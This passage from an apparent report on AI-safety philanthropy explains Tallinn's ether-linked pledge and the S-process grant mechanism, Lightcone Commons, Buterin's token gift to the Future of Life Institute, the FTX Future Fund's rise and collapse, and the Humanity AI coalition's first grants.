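In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (Tallinn, 2020), Tallinn publicly committed to making grants each year from 2020 to 2024 worth at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Ether's lowest price in 2021 was $718.11, so he owed $14.4 million and gave $22 million, as he reported in *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2022). In 2024 he owed $42 million and gave $51 million, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025).

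Under the formula, his giving would rise with the cryptocurrency market, but he would not owe more than he could pay. If he had set aside 20,000 ether for the year, he could have sold it on any day for at least the sum he owed. But if the price fell to $100 at any point in the year, he would have owed only $2 million, so the recipients shared the risk of a fall in price.

Tallinn counted only "endpoint grants", which reach the organisations that do the work. Under this rule, Musk's $5.7 billion gift to his own foundation would not have counted until the foundation spent it. The Giving Pledge, by contrast, sets no yearly amount.

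Tallinn's commitment has expired, but he has kept giving. He gives the fund's evaluators a list of priorities, which for the past two years has had two parts. The first is to restrict AI through certification of data centres, speed limits, liability laws, labelling requirements, committees with a veto and off-switches. Tallinn funds people to design these restrictions, which are the kind Thiel fears. The second is to support useful alternatives, such as AI that assists human intelligence, better medical technology, safety specifications and controls built into hardware. The fund had already run a separate $4.1 million round for hardware controls in 2024.

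In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund added three smaller funding rounds, for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement technologies, each with an estimated $2 million to $4 million. The organisers wanted to reach groups the fund had rarely supported, and also saw links to AI. They argued, for example, that how humanity treats animals now may influence how AI systems treat all sentient life.

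### How the S-process divides the money

Tallinn, Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka developed the "S-process", the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method for recommending grants, according to the fund's *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*. The S stands for "simulation", because evaluators can see where the money would go before anyone spends it.

The evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders, review the applications and declare any conflicts of interest. For each applicant, a recommender estimates the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how quickly the value falls in between. The program then distributes imaginary money in steps of about $1,000. Each recommender's money goes to the applicant for whom the next dollar is worth most by that recommender's estimates. Every payment lowers the value of the next one to the same applicant,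 no matter which recommender's money was used.

Over a series of meetings, the recommenders look at the results, argue about their biggest disagreements and revise their curves. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders. He might trust one of them most with the first million dollars but prefer to give the second million to another. He can also adjust the final grants.

Suppose Ana and Ben each control $300,000 and pay it out in steps of $100,000. They assign these values to the first, second and third payments an applicant receives:

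| Applicant | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Policy group | 10, 8, 6 | 9, 7, 3 |
| Training course | 9, 5, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Lone mathematician | 0, 0, 0 | 8, 6, 4 |

Ana goes first and they take turns:

| Turn | Payment | Value to the payer | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Ana | Policy group, first | 10 | Training course, 9 |
| 2, Ben | Mathematician, first | 8 | Policy group, 7 |
| 3, Ana | Training course, first | 9 | Policy group, 8 |
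| 4, Ben | Policy group, second | 7 | Mathematician, 6 |
| 5, Ana | Policy group, third | 6 | Training course, 5 |
| 6, Ben | Mathematician, second | 6 | Training course, 2 |

The policy group ends up with $300,000, the mathematician with $200,000 and the training course with $100,000. Ana thinks the mathematician's work is worthless, so it would have lost a majority vote, which would require both her and Ben to agree. Here, Ben can fund it without her. If Tallinn trusted Ana more and gave her $500,000 and Ben $100,000, the mathematician would get only $100,000.

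The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* explains that the process deliberately favours projects that excite at least one recommender over projects that everybody finds acceptable. Research that looks strange to most experts therefore has a chance of being funded, as MIRI's mathematics did.

But a harmful project also needs only one recommender's support. Suppose each of six recommenders independently has a 5% chance of mistakenly wanting to fund such a project. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, whereas the chance that a majority does is less than one in 10,000. Discussion should catch some mistakes, and Tallinn can refuse a grant. In 2022 recommenders could also publicly dissociate themselves from grants they opposed. These safeguards matter most when a project could do serious damage, because a useless grant only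 wastes money.

Recommenders can also manipulate the process. If Ben pretends to see no value in the policy group, Ana pays for its second grant herself, and he gives all his money to the mathematician. The policy group then gets $200,000 and the mathematician $300,000. Ben has exchanged a payment he valued at 3 for one he valued at 4. In a conversation that Chen published as *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka said this is one reason for the funder to decide last, after looking for signs of such behaviour.

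Applicants have an incentive to ask for more than they need. Let the value of a dollar fall in a straight line from *a* for the first dollar to zero once the applicant has *m* dollars. If the money runs out when the best remaining use has a value of *c*, the applicant gets

*m*(1 − *c*/*a*)

When *a* is 10 and *c* is 5, this is half of *m*. An applicant who convinces a recommender that it could use $400,000 instead of $200,000 therefore gets $200,000 instead of $100,000, although its first dollar does no more good than before. Recommenders can counter this by changing the shape of the curve, but only if they notice that the applicant has overstated how much it could use.

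### The rounds of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the fund had twelve recommenders, with six in the Main Track, three in the Freedom Track and three in the Fairness Track. The Freedom Track was concerned with preventing concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track with using AI to help people who have little power. The fund also added an artificial recommender that averaged everyone's curves.

Recommended grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round totalled $34.3 million, although the fund had expected $10 million to $20 million. About $29 million went to AI and $2.5 million to protection against biological threats, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The rest went to causes such as fertility, longevity and forecasting. Universities got very little, with Cornell, Toronto and Oxford receiving $582,000 between them, all for work on AI. Eight organisations received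 about a third of the money.

| Recipient | Work | Amount | Largest share from one track |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Forecasts of AI's development | $2,035,000 | Main, 75% |
| AI Policy Institute | Polling and policy | $1,635,000 | Main, 59% |
| MIRI | Campaign to halt the AI race | $1,607,000 | Freedom, 97% |
| SecureDNA | Screening orders for synthetic DNA | $1,500,000 | Main, 95% |
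| Lightcone Infrastructure | Runs the forum LessWrong | $1,311,000 | Main, 95% |
| Palisade Research | Demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour | $1,133,000 | Main, 42% |
| RAND's technology and security centre | Policy research | $1,022,000 | Freedom, 73% |
| PIBBSS | Brings researchers from other fields into AI safety | $1,014,000 | Freedom, 99% |

The Fairness Track gave nothing to any of the eight, so none would have received a grant if all three tracks had needed to contribute. Its members may have left these organisations to the other tracks rather than disliked them. Tallinn's influence shows in the amounts each track directed. The fund had estimated at most $4 million for the Freedom Track, but its three recommenders directed $14 million, while the Fairness Track's three directed $1.8 million.

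More than $9 million of the total was in matching pledges, which recipients could collect only by raising money elsewhere. Tallinn called this an experiment to encourage wider fundraising, because the fund's money had become "ridiculously contested". Applicants who accepted a match improved their chances, since the program counted the outside money as part of the grant's benefit. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025) lists good uses for money beyond what Tallinn was providing.

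The fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its rounds in 2026. Manifund's November survey put the fund's expected giving to AI safety that year at $64 million and listed Moskovitz as a funder alongside Tallinn.

### Lightcone Commons

Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, launched a second platform on the same principles in 2026. It is for donors who can give at least $100,000 a year but don't want to build a foundation. In *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), he argues that rich people often put relatives or old friends in charge of their giving because they can't tell which strangers to trust. On his platform, donors can read the applications and evaluations and see what each evaluator would do with the donors' money before committing any of it.

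Funders who want the same project share its cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one has a budget of $10 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while another has a budget of $5 million and would give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone. In total, the first pays about $67,000 and the second about $83,000. This reduces the temptation to hold back and hope that somebody else will pay.

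Habryka planned to distribute $15 million to $25 million in the first round, announce the recommendations around 23 October 2026, and hold a new round every three months. Tallinn offered $10 million if others contributed as much. Other donors on Habryka's provisional list had offered about $14 million, including about $5 million from Moskovitz. Habryka hoped that later rounds would be about as large and would grow over time.

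The platform charges a fee of 5% on top of the grants, and evaluators receive two of those five percentage points. An evaluator who directs $2 million therefore earns $40,000. The payment supports work that might otherwise go undone, but it also gives evaluators a reason not to advise funders to wait for better projects.

### A small community with little time

People who understand this field well enough to judge it often work for the organisations seeking money. Two of the six Main Track recommenders in 2025, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, worked for MIRI, the third-largest recipient. Recommenders can't fund organisations with which they have a conflict of interest, and MIRI got only $46,000 from the Main Track. The rule seems to have prevented direct self-dealing, but it can't stop recommenders from favouring friends or people who may assess them the following year.

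Tallinn and the fund had other ties to recipients and recommenders. Lightcone Infrastructure received $1.3 million through a process that its chief executive had helped design. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another Main Track recommender, had run the Cambridge centre that Tallinn co-founded. Tallinn brings in new people, and the two specialist tracks widened the range of opinion. But three of the six recommenders named in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) returned the following year.

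Chen, who has applied to the fund, called its application the most complicated he had ever seen. Habryka objected that applicants had to answer questions in several forms and then request an early payment, called a speculation grant, whether or not they needed one. Trusted individuals make these grants from their own budgets. The money usually arrives within about a month of approval, while a full round takes six to eight months. Applicants who don't get a speculation grant rarely reach the main round.

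In 2025 the Secure AI Project had already received $520,000 in early funding when the recommenders settled on $383,000, and the fund let it keep the difference. Habryka said that in 2026 the fund suddenly stopped early payments to advocacy groups, and that about 25 organisations had been expecting them. He guessed that between $3 million and $10 million was at stake. He was planning a rival platform at the time, so his account may be harsher than the fund's own would be.

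Recommenders face hundreds of applications, and Habryka considers it "insane" that the fund wants each of them to look at every one. Another commenter replied to his launch announcement that they only have to skim the applications, not evaluate them all. But a recommender with 50 hours to skim 300 applications would have ten minutes for each. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's program officer spent about 100 hours on MIRI alone in 2016.

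That comparison is slightly unfair, because many recommenders have known the main applicants for years. But it suggests that the process works better for familiar organisations than for outsiders, although its designers wanted unusual projects to have a chance. On Lightcone Commons, evaluators can ignore subjects they don't understand. Habryka estimates they will need at least 40 to 50 hours initially and 20 to 30 hours for each later round. A funder who relies on the evaluators can reach a decision in about ten hours.

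### Shares in the companies he fears

Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and sat on its board before Google bought the company in 2014. In May 2021 he led Anthropic's first major funding round, which raised $124 million. The other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic, all of whom also fund AI safety. Longterm Wiki's *Jaan Tallinn* puts his lifetime giving to AI safety at about $150 million and roughly estimates his stake in Anthropic at $2 billion to $6 billion or more, which is at least 13 times as much.

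Tallinn has given two reasons for investing in such companies: his money replaces money from people who care less about safety, and as an investor he can raise his concerns with the people building the technology. The first reason holds only if the company would have raised the same amount without him. That is plausible for a famous company that turns investors away, but less so for Anthropic in 2021, which was only a few months old and had no product. The lead investor in a young company often persuades others to join, so Tallinn may have increased Anthropic's budget.

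It is also unclear how much influence he gained. He told Semafor in 2023 that he thought his strategy had failed. In March of that year, he had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause, but none of the leading AI companies paused.

Tallinn's investments give him a financial reason to oppose strict regulation, yet he funds campaigns for it. Vetoes, speed limits and off-switches would apply to Anthropic as well as its competitors, and they could cost him far more than he gives away in a year. Some rules could benefit him by protecting established companies from new ones. Data-centre certification might do this, since a rich company can afford it more easily than a small one, but it is hard to see how an investor would profit from an off-switch.

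## Two cryptocurrency fortunes: Vitalik Buterin and the FTX Future Fund

Tallinn tied his giving to the price of ether, and Vitalik Buterin, one of ether's inventors, became a larger donor than Tallinn. In May 2021 Buterin began giving away tokens that strangers had sent him unasked. The Future of Life Institute received some of them, which it valued at about $665 million. In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched a charity, the Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year. The fund closed that November, when FTX collapsed and it emerged that the exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been taking customers' money.

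### Half the supply of a joke currency

Buterin was already working on Ethereum when he won a Thiel Fellowship in 2014. In 2020 the creators of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu sent him half of all its tokens. They did it to promote the coin, according to his account in CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*. By May 2021 a craze for dog-themed coins had made his tokens worth billions of dollars on paper.

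On 12 May Buterin sent about 50 trillion of them, nominally worth more than $1 billion, to a fund for Covid relief in India that the entrepreneur Sandeep Nailwal had announced 18 days earlier. He then destroyed about 90% of the rest, saying he didn't want that kind of power. He promised the remainder to a charity that would also try to prevent large-scale loss of life but with "a more long-term orientation". He chose the Future of Life Institute, which had run Musk's 2015 grant competition.

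Smaller gifts went to organisations that rarely share a donor. GiveWell received about $50 million in ether. MIRI received ether, and the Methuselah Foundation, whose work on ageing Thiel had backed in 2006, received ether and another dog-themed coin.

None of the recipients of dog-themed coins could expect to raise their full paper value, because a market price applies only to the next small sale. Some exchanges set prices with a formula that shows the problem clearly. A pool holds *T* tokens and *D* dollars, and the exchange keeps *T* × *D* constant. Someone who sells *s* tokens to the pool receives

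*D* × *s* ÷ (*T* + *s*)

Suppose the pool holds 1 trillion tokens and $20 million, so that a token costs $0.00002. At that price 50 trillion tokens are worth $1 billion, but anyone who sold them all at once would get only $19.6 million. A charity can raise much more by selling slowly on several exchanges while new buyers arrive, but the price may fall before it finishes.

The Indian fund had collected about $430 million from all its donors by mid-October 2021, less than half the paper value of Buterin's gift. It had spent only $36 million by then, although it had agreed with UNICEF to buy 160 million syringes. In early 2022 it returned $100 million to Buterin, who wanted to spend it on riskier Covid research.

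The Future of Life Institute received $670.5 million in contributions in 2021 and lost $123.6 million selling assets, according to the tax returns in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. Accountants value a gift on the day it arrives, so selling it later for less is recorded as a loss. The institute lost another $150.8 million on investments in 2022. If all these losses came out of Buterin's gift, about $390 million of it remained, more than 800 times what the institute had raised in 2020.

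### How the institute has used the money

| Year | Total spending, $ million | Of which grants to charities, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.5 | Not given |
| 2021 | 16.1 | Not given |
| 2022 | 379.0 | 372.7 |
| 2023 | 16.3 | 9.2 |
| 2024 | 17.4 | 7.3 |
| 2025 | 46.2 | 26.7 |

The Future of Life Institute's enormous grants in 2022 probably went towards its endowment rather than ordinary charity. They left the institute with $11.6 million, and a year later it had only $1.2 million. But the institute's *Finances* reports that in 2024 individual and new donors provided just $85,000 and an endowment covered the rest of its costs. Its *Audited Financial Statements* record $21.05 million in gifts of investments that year. Most of the endowment therefore seems to be held by separate organisations, which pass money back when the institute needs it. The 2022 accounts give only a total for grants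 and don't name the recipients, so they don't show how much of Buterin's gift went into the endowment.

Some of the money pays for research, including AI safety fellowships named after Buterin. Much of the institute's other work is political. In 2024 it backed a California bill on the safety of advanced AI, which the governor vetoed, and campaigned for a ban on deepfakes and a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026). It also recruited experts to grade the safety practices of six AI companies. Its grants that year included ten of $15,000 each for papers on how AI might affect poverty, health care, energy and climate change. Its spending on media and outreach rose from $1.9 million in 2024 to $5.8 million in 2025.

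Buterin has since said that his gift doesn't mean he agrees with the institute's current politics. CryptoPotato reports that he fears big political campaigns about AI safety could lead to authoritarian outcomes or a worldwide backlash, with governments and companies fighting for control of the technology. Thiel fears something similar, but Buterin hasn't turned against AI safety as a cause.

Buterin has little control over how the money is spent. Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, a later edition of the same page, calls his gift "unconditional" and says he has no formal or informal role in decisions. The institute values this independence, and its researchers need not worry that an annoyed donor will cancel next year's budget. But the institute had spent less than half a million dollars the year before his gift, most of it from a small group of supporters, so Buterin couldn't have known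 what it would do with a thousand times as much.

### A fund built for speed

Bankman-Fried had decided at 20 to "earn to give", or take a well-paid job to donate the income. He worked as a trader before founding FTX. When it launched in February 2022, the Future Fund (2022) named him as its main donor and said three colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, had also made major contributions. Nick Beckstead, who had once argued with Karnofsky about tiny probabilities, ran the fund with a team that included the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism.

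The FTX Future Fund aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It was interested in AI safety, pandemics, economic growth, relations between great powers and better institutions, and it especially wanted projects that could one day spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It planned to spend at least $100 million in 2022 but said it could in principle spend up to $1 billion.

The Future Fund's open call gave people three weeks to apply and drew more than 1,700 applications. The fund also tried *regranting*, which means giving chosen individuals a budget to make grants on the funder's behalf. It started with 21 regrantors and soon had more than 100, most with budgets between $100,000 and a few million dollars. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reports that the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by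 the end of June.

| Route | Grants and investments | Total, $ million | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | 31 | $185,000 |
| Open call | 69 | 26 | $377,000 |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | 73 | $2.9 million |

The fund's staff decided where more than half of the money went, although the fund described its approach as highly decentralised. AI received about $20 million (15% of the total), less than biological risks ($30 million) or effective altruism itself ($34 million). One grant of $100,000 paid for prizes for the best criticism of effective altruism.

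Beckstead's team had several reasons for moving fast. They expected to have far more money later, so they treated 2022 as a year of experiments to learn how to spend it, and a cautious trial might have taught them little. They also thought their own time was scarcer than money, and regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. In its announcement of the regranting program, the Future Fund (2022) also argued that large funders miss opportunities that people with local knowledge can see.

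Most of the Future Fund's regrants took no more than 72 hours, and a quick answer can matter. A regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student who soon had to answer a job offer from a law firm. The fund approved $175,000 within 24 hours, and Leach went into biosecurity policy instead of joining the firm.

The speed had drawbacks. Regrantors' budgets expired after six months and their pay depended partly on the volume of their grants, so they had some reason to spend money they might otherwise have left unspent. More than half had made no grants by June, so these incentives can't have been overwhelming. The fund also kept regrantors' names private, which protected them from lobbying but made it harder for outsiders to spot favouritism. Even so, Beckstead and colleagues judged that they would have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by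 value, without deferring to the regrantor.

The staff screened each regrant for possible harm and conflicts of interest. These checks covered the recipients and gave them no information about whether the donor could keep paying.

### Unpaid promises and money to return

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's team had resigned the day before, saying that the fund would be unable to honour many of its committed grants. EA Forum's *Future Fund* puts the fund's lifetime grants at around $100 million, less than the fund had reported by June. Grants that were promised but never paid may explain part of the difference.

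Bankman-Fried had let Alameda Research, a trading firm he owned, secretly borrow billions of dollars that customers had deposited at FTX. He and his colleagues used the money to cover losses, make investments, buy property and give to politicians. When customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, FTX was about $8 billion short. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and he was sentenced to 25 years in prison. Ellison, Wang and Singh, the other three donors named at the fund's launch, pleaded guilty and testified against him.

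Recipients who had already been paid also risked having to return the money. Under American bankruptcy law, the managers of a bankrupt company's estate can often recover gifts the company made in the previous two years if it was insolvent at the time, even when the recipients knew nothing of any fraud. Unlike a supplier, a charity usually can't argue that it gave the company goods of equal value in return. The Future Fund was less than nine months old, so every grant it had paid fell within those two years.

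Suppose a research group had been granted $600,000 and had spent the half it had received on salaries. After FTX collapsed, the group would have needed $300,000 to finish the project and might have owed another $300,000 to the bankruptcy estate, a potential shortfall as large as the original grant.

In December 2022, FTX's new managers invited recipients of FTX money to return it voluntarily and reserved the right to sue those who didn't. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed several of effective altruism's main organisations, later settled for about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, led by Paul Christiano, said it would return $1.25 million because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. In 2023, the estate sought records from the Center for AI Safety about $6.5 million that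 FTX had given it.

Other funders replaced some of the money. Open Philanthropy invited emergency applications from grantees working on AI, biosecurity or building the longtermist community. It was willing to consider grantees who had never received their promised grants and those who wanted to set money aside for creditors or depositors. But its own resources now had to cover a field that had lost a major funder, so that month it paused most new longtermist commitments while it decided how much stricter to be.

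### A lump sum and a promise

The Future of Life Institute received its tokens within weeks of Buterin's decision. It lost a great deal when it sold them and when markets fell, but it knew how much was left and could plan around it. An endowment of $372.7 million, the amount it granted in 2022, would produce about $15 million a year at a 4% payout, close to what the institute spent in each of 2023 and 2024. With that backing, it could promise fellowships covering five years of a doctorate. At the 2025 rate of spending, the same sum would last about eight years if it earned nothing.

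A promised flow is harder to plan around. Suppose a funder offers a group $1 million a year for three years, and there is a 10% chance each year that the funder fails before paying. The expected total is

$0.9 million + $0.81 million + $0.73 million ≈ $2.44 million

There is a 27% chance that the money stops before the third payment, even though the discount on $3 million looks modest. If it does stop, a group working on a five-year problem may already have hired people who turned down other jobs. The group can protect itself by holding the first year's money in reserve, but a funder that wants quick results may dislike that.

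The Future Fund divided its money among 262 recipients, while Buterin's largest gift to AI safety went to one institute, whose judgment determined what the gift would achieve. The fund's method was much better for learning which projects work. But its recipients all depended on the same company, and when it failed they turned to the same few remaining funders at once, so each had less chance of finding help than if it alone had been in trouble.

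Buterin's gift was also safer because he owned what he gave away. Even if Bankman-Fried had put $665 million into an endowment in one irrevocable payment, the estate could have tried to recover it.

### Did expected-value reasoning encourage the fraud?

Critics of effective altruism had strong evidence that Bankman-Fried took expected value to extremes. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him an imaginary game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried was willing to keep playing, double or nothing, which is the kind of fanaticism that worries philosophers. Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2%, so after ten rounds it is 1.22, but the chance that anything still exists is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

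At Sam Bankman-Fried's trial, Caroline Ellison testified that he had called himself a utilitarian and thought rules against lying and stealing didn't fit into that framework. If she was right, his moral theory at least helped him excuse what he was doing.

There was also a respectable argument for taking large risks to earn money for charity. A second million dollars adds much less to a person's comfort than the first, but a second million spent on malaria nets may save nearly as many lives as the first. A donor should therefore accept gambles that would be foolish for someone saving for retirement. This argument applies to a small donor, but Bankman-Fried was planning to become one of the largest funders in a few small fields, where returns fall as spending grows. Suppose again that the good done rises with the square root of the money. A gamble that either doubles the budget or loses all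 of it is then worth taking only if the chance of success is above 1/√2, or about 71%. At 51%, the gamble reduces the expected good by about 28%.

Even that calculation leaves out the customers, who had not agreed to gamble. The fraud looks far worse once their losses, the harm to other charities and the damage to the movement's reputation are included. A competent expected-value calculation would therefore have shown that he should stop, but people often leave out the harms of something they want to do, which is one reason to have rules.

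Effective altruists pointed out that they had such rules. After the collapse, MacAskill cited passages from his own work and from other leading members of the movement that rejected doing serious harm to achieve a good outcome. Two months earlier, Karnofsky had warned that trying to maximise anything without moderation is dangerous. By this account, Bankman-Fried broke the movement's principles, and the movement was one of his victims. He also told a journalist shortly after the bankruptcy that much of his talk about ethics had been a front, so his philosophy may have had little influence on him. The financier Bernard Madoff ran an even more famous fraud without any of these ideas, and when it collapsed in 2008, several conventional foundations that had invested with him had to close.

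The defence is more convincing about what the movement taught than about how it treated its richest donor. *Time* reported in 2023 that former colleagues had warned several leading effective altruists about Bankman-Fried's conduct in 2018 and 2019. The complaints concerned his honesty and management. A law firm that investigated for Effective Ventures found no evidence that anyone there had known of the fraud. Still, a movement that judges gifts by their consequences had an unusually strong reason to keep a donor who might give away billions.

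FTX's later recoveries don't justify the gamble. Its estate received about $1.3 billion for a stake in Anthropic that had cost $500 million, and it arranged to repay most customers the dollar value of their accounts in November 2022, with interest. Many still missed the large rise in cryptocurrency prices that followed. The judge who sentenced Bankman-Fried compared him to a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas and wins, and saw no reason to give him a lighter sentence for being lucky.

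### Reserves, checks and more donors

Charities can't rely on checking donors to prevent a repeat. Professional investors, including Sequoia Capital and Singapore's state investor Temasek, examined FTX before investing and still lost hundreds of millions of dollars. A small research group would hardly have done better, but it can ask simpler questions, such as which legal entity will pay and whether a large grant can arrive in advance. Effective Ventures said it had strengthened its checks on large donors, and it has been separating its projects into independent organisations so that one legal claim no longer threatens all of them.

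The Future of Life Institute screens donors for conflicts of interest instead. It refuses money from governments, large technology companies and any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, and it specifically excludes Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI. This policy protects its independence, but an organisation with an endowment can more easily afford to turn down donations.

Regranting continued after the Future Fund ended. Manifund started its own program in 2023 and publishes the names of its regrantors and their grants, which addresses one of the objections to the Future Fund's program.

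Many recipients now also seek more donors. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, said in an Associated Press report that effective altruists have learned not to depend too heavily on any one funder. If four funders each had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, all four would fail in the same year only once in 10,000 years on average. But technology fortunes tend to fall at the same time. In 2022, when cryptocurrency prices crashed, shares in Facebook's parent company, the source of Moskovitz's wealth, lost almost two-thirds of their value.

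Funding has also been slow to diversify, despite advice to do so. Coefficient Giving still expects to provide more than half of the main AI-safety funders' money in 2026. The Future of Life Institute reports receiving more than 1,800 donations since its early days, but the $85,000 it raised from individual and new donors in 2024 would have covered less than two days of its spending that year.

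## How older foundations chose to fund work on AI

Most of the donors in the previous cases made their money in technology, and many began funding work on AI because they feared it might end humanity. Foundations that usually support the arts, education or reducing inequality started later, for other reasons. In October 2025, ten of them launched Humanity AI, a coalition that promises $500 million over five years to give people outside the technology companies a say in how AI develops. Its first grants went mainly to policy institutes, journalism and public discussions in libraries, and almost nothing went to preventing a catastrophe.

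### Ten foundations and five themes

MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* names the members as the Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations, Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment. They agreed on five themes:

| Theme | What the founders want |
|---|---|
| Democracy | Rules for AI that protect rights and freedoms |
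| Education | AI that serves students' interests |
| Humanities and culture | Protection of artists' work from theft |
| Labor and economy | AI that helps workers instead of replacing them |
| Security | High standards for those who build and use AI |

A foundation that joins the $500 million commitment must make grants under at least one theme, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025), so it can join without spending anything on security. The security theme is also narrower than an AI-safety donor might expect. The founders mention national security, but their examples are driverless cars and automated credit decisions.

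The older foundations' main concern is who makes the decisions about AI. John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, said that the stakes were too high to leave them to "a handful of companies and leaders within them". Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) cites Pew Research Center surveys in which half of American adults felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 55% wanted more control over its use in their own lives. This reason for giving doesn't depend on how likely disaster is, because someone who accepts it would object to a few companies making these decisions even if they made them well.

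MacArthur and Omidyar Network co-chair the coalition, according to Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025). A steering committee of funders sets the strategy, and the executive director reports to its co-chairs (Humanity AI, *Executive Director*, job advertisement). Members can make "aligned" grants from their own budgets or contribute to a pooled fund, which Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages. The founders describe all of this money as new investment, but outsiders can't easily tell how much the members would have spent on these subjects anyway.

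The coalition has ten members, so it depends less on any one donor than the field of AI safety does, but it has moved slowly. It announced its first pooled grants in May 2026, seven months after its launch, whereas the FTX Future Fund made 262 grants and investments in about four months. In July the coalition appointed its first executive director, Beth Goldberg, who had led research at Google's incubator Jigsaw for eight years (Omidyar Network, *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society*, 2026).

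### What the first grants pay for

The pooled fund gave $8 million in May 2026. The MacArthur Foundation separately gave $10 million, which its *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* itemises. This table combines the grants that the two foundations list, in millions of dollars.

| Recipient | Pooled fund | MacArthur | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data & Society and its partner | 3.0 | 0.5 | Public discussions of AI, including in libraries |
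| AI Now Institute | 0.5 | 2.0 | Accountability for AI's effects; national security |
| Brookings Institution | – | 2.0 | Advice to policymakers |
| London School of Economics | – | 2.0 | A forum on AI and social science |
| Pulitzer Center | 0.5 | 1.0 | Journalism about AI |
| New America | – | 1.0 | International dialogue on AI |
| Washington Center for Equitable Growth | – | 1.0 | Measuring AI's effects on work |
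| Human Rights Data Analysis Group | – | 0.5 | AI infrastructure for civil society |
| Seven others | 3.5 | – | Civil liberties, foreign policy, art, education and other work |

None of the stated purposes mentions extinction, engineered pandemics or losing control of an AI system. The closest are MacArthur's grants to AI Now for national security and to New America for work that includes geopolitics, and the pooled fund's $500,000 for the Council on Foreign Relations. Together they come to $3.5 million, or 20% of the $17.5 million in the table, though much of that work will probably not concern these risks. The listed grants are a small sample, only 3.5% of the $500 million.

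In September the coalition invited applications for another $10 million, but only for work on education, labor and the arts (Humanity AI, 2026). Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers American groups $75,000 to $1 million each. Workers, students, artists or others affected by AI must lead the projects, which might include a teachers' assembly to write rules for schools or a campaign against AI surveillance at work. The call excludes projects that consist mainly of research. A mathematician's proposal to study the control of very powerful AI would therefore be ineligible because of its subject, leadership and method.

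### AI as a subject for university donors

Conventional donors had been giving large sums for AI long before Humanity AI, mostly to universities. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors Pour $583 Million Into Artificial-Intelligence Programs and Research* (2018) counted nine donors who had announced gifts since 2015. Stephen Schwarzman, co-founder of the investment firm Blackstone, gave 60% of the total in a single gift of $350 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The gift paid for a College of Computing, named after him, to work on new technology and the ethical use of AI.

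The smaller gifts followed the same pattern. Dwight Diercks, an executive at Nvidia, gave $34 million for a computing center at the Milwaukee School of Engineering. Austin McChord, who founded a cybersecurity company, gave his old university $20 million to hire teachers of AI and cybersecurity. Neil Bluhm, a property investor, gave a Chicago hospital system $25 million to apply AI to heart disease. Musk's $10 million for the Future of Life Institute made up 1.7% of the total. The list leaves out Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, but even with it, most of the money would have gone to using AI or teaching people to build it.

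These donors got the usual rewards of giving to a university, including Schwarzman's name on the college. But someone who fears advanced AI might see such a gift as harmful, because a college that trains thousands of students to build AI may speed up its development far more than its ethics courses make it safer.

In 2019 Schwarzman gave Oxford £150 million, about twice James Martin's gift of 2005, for a humanities centre that would house a new Institute for Ethics in AI. The institute belongs to the philosophy faculty, which had also housed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. The faculty could therefore accommodate philosophers who studied AI, provided they approached the subject in a way it recognised.

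### MacArthur leaves nuclear security

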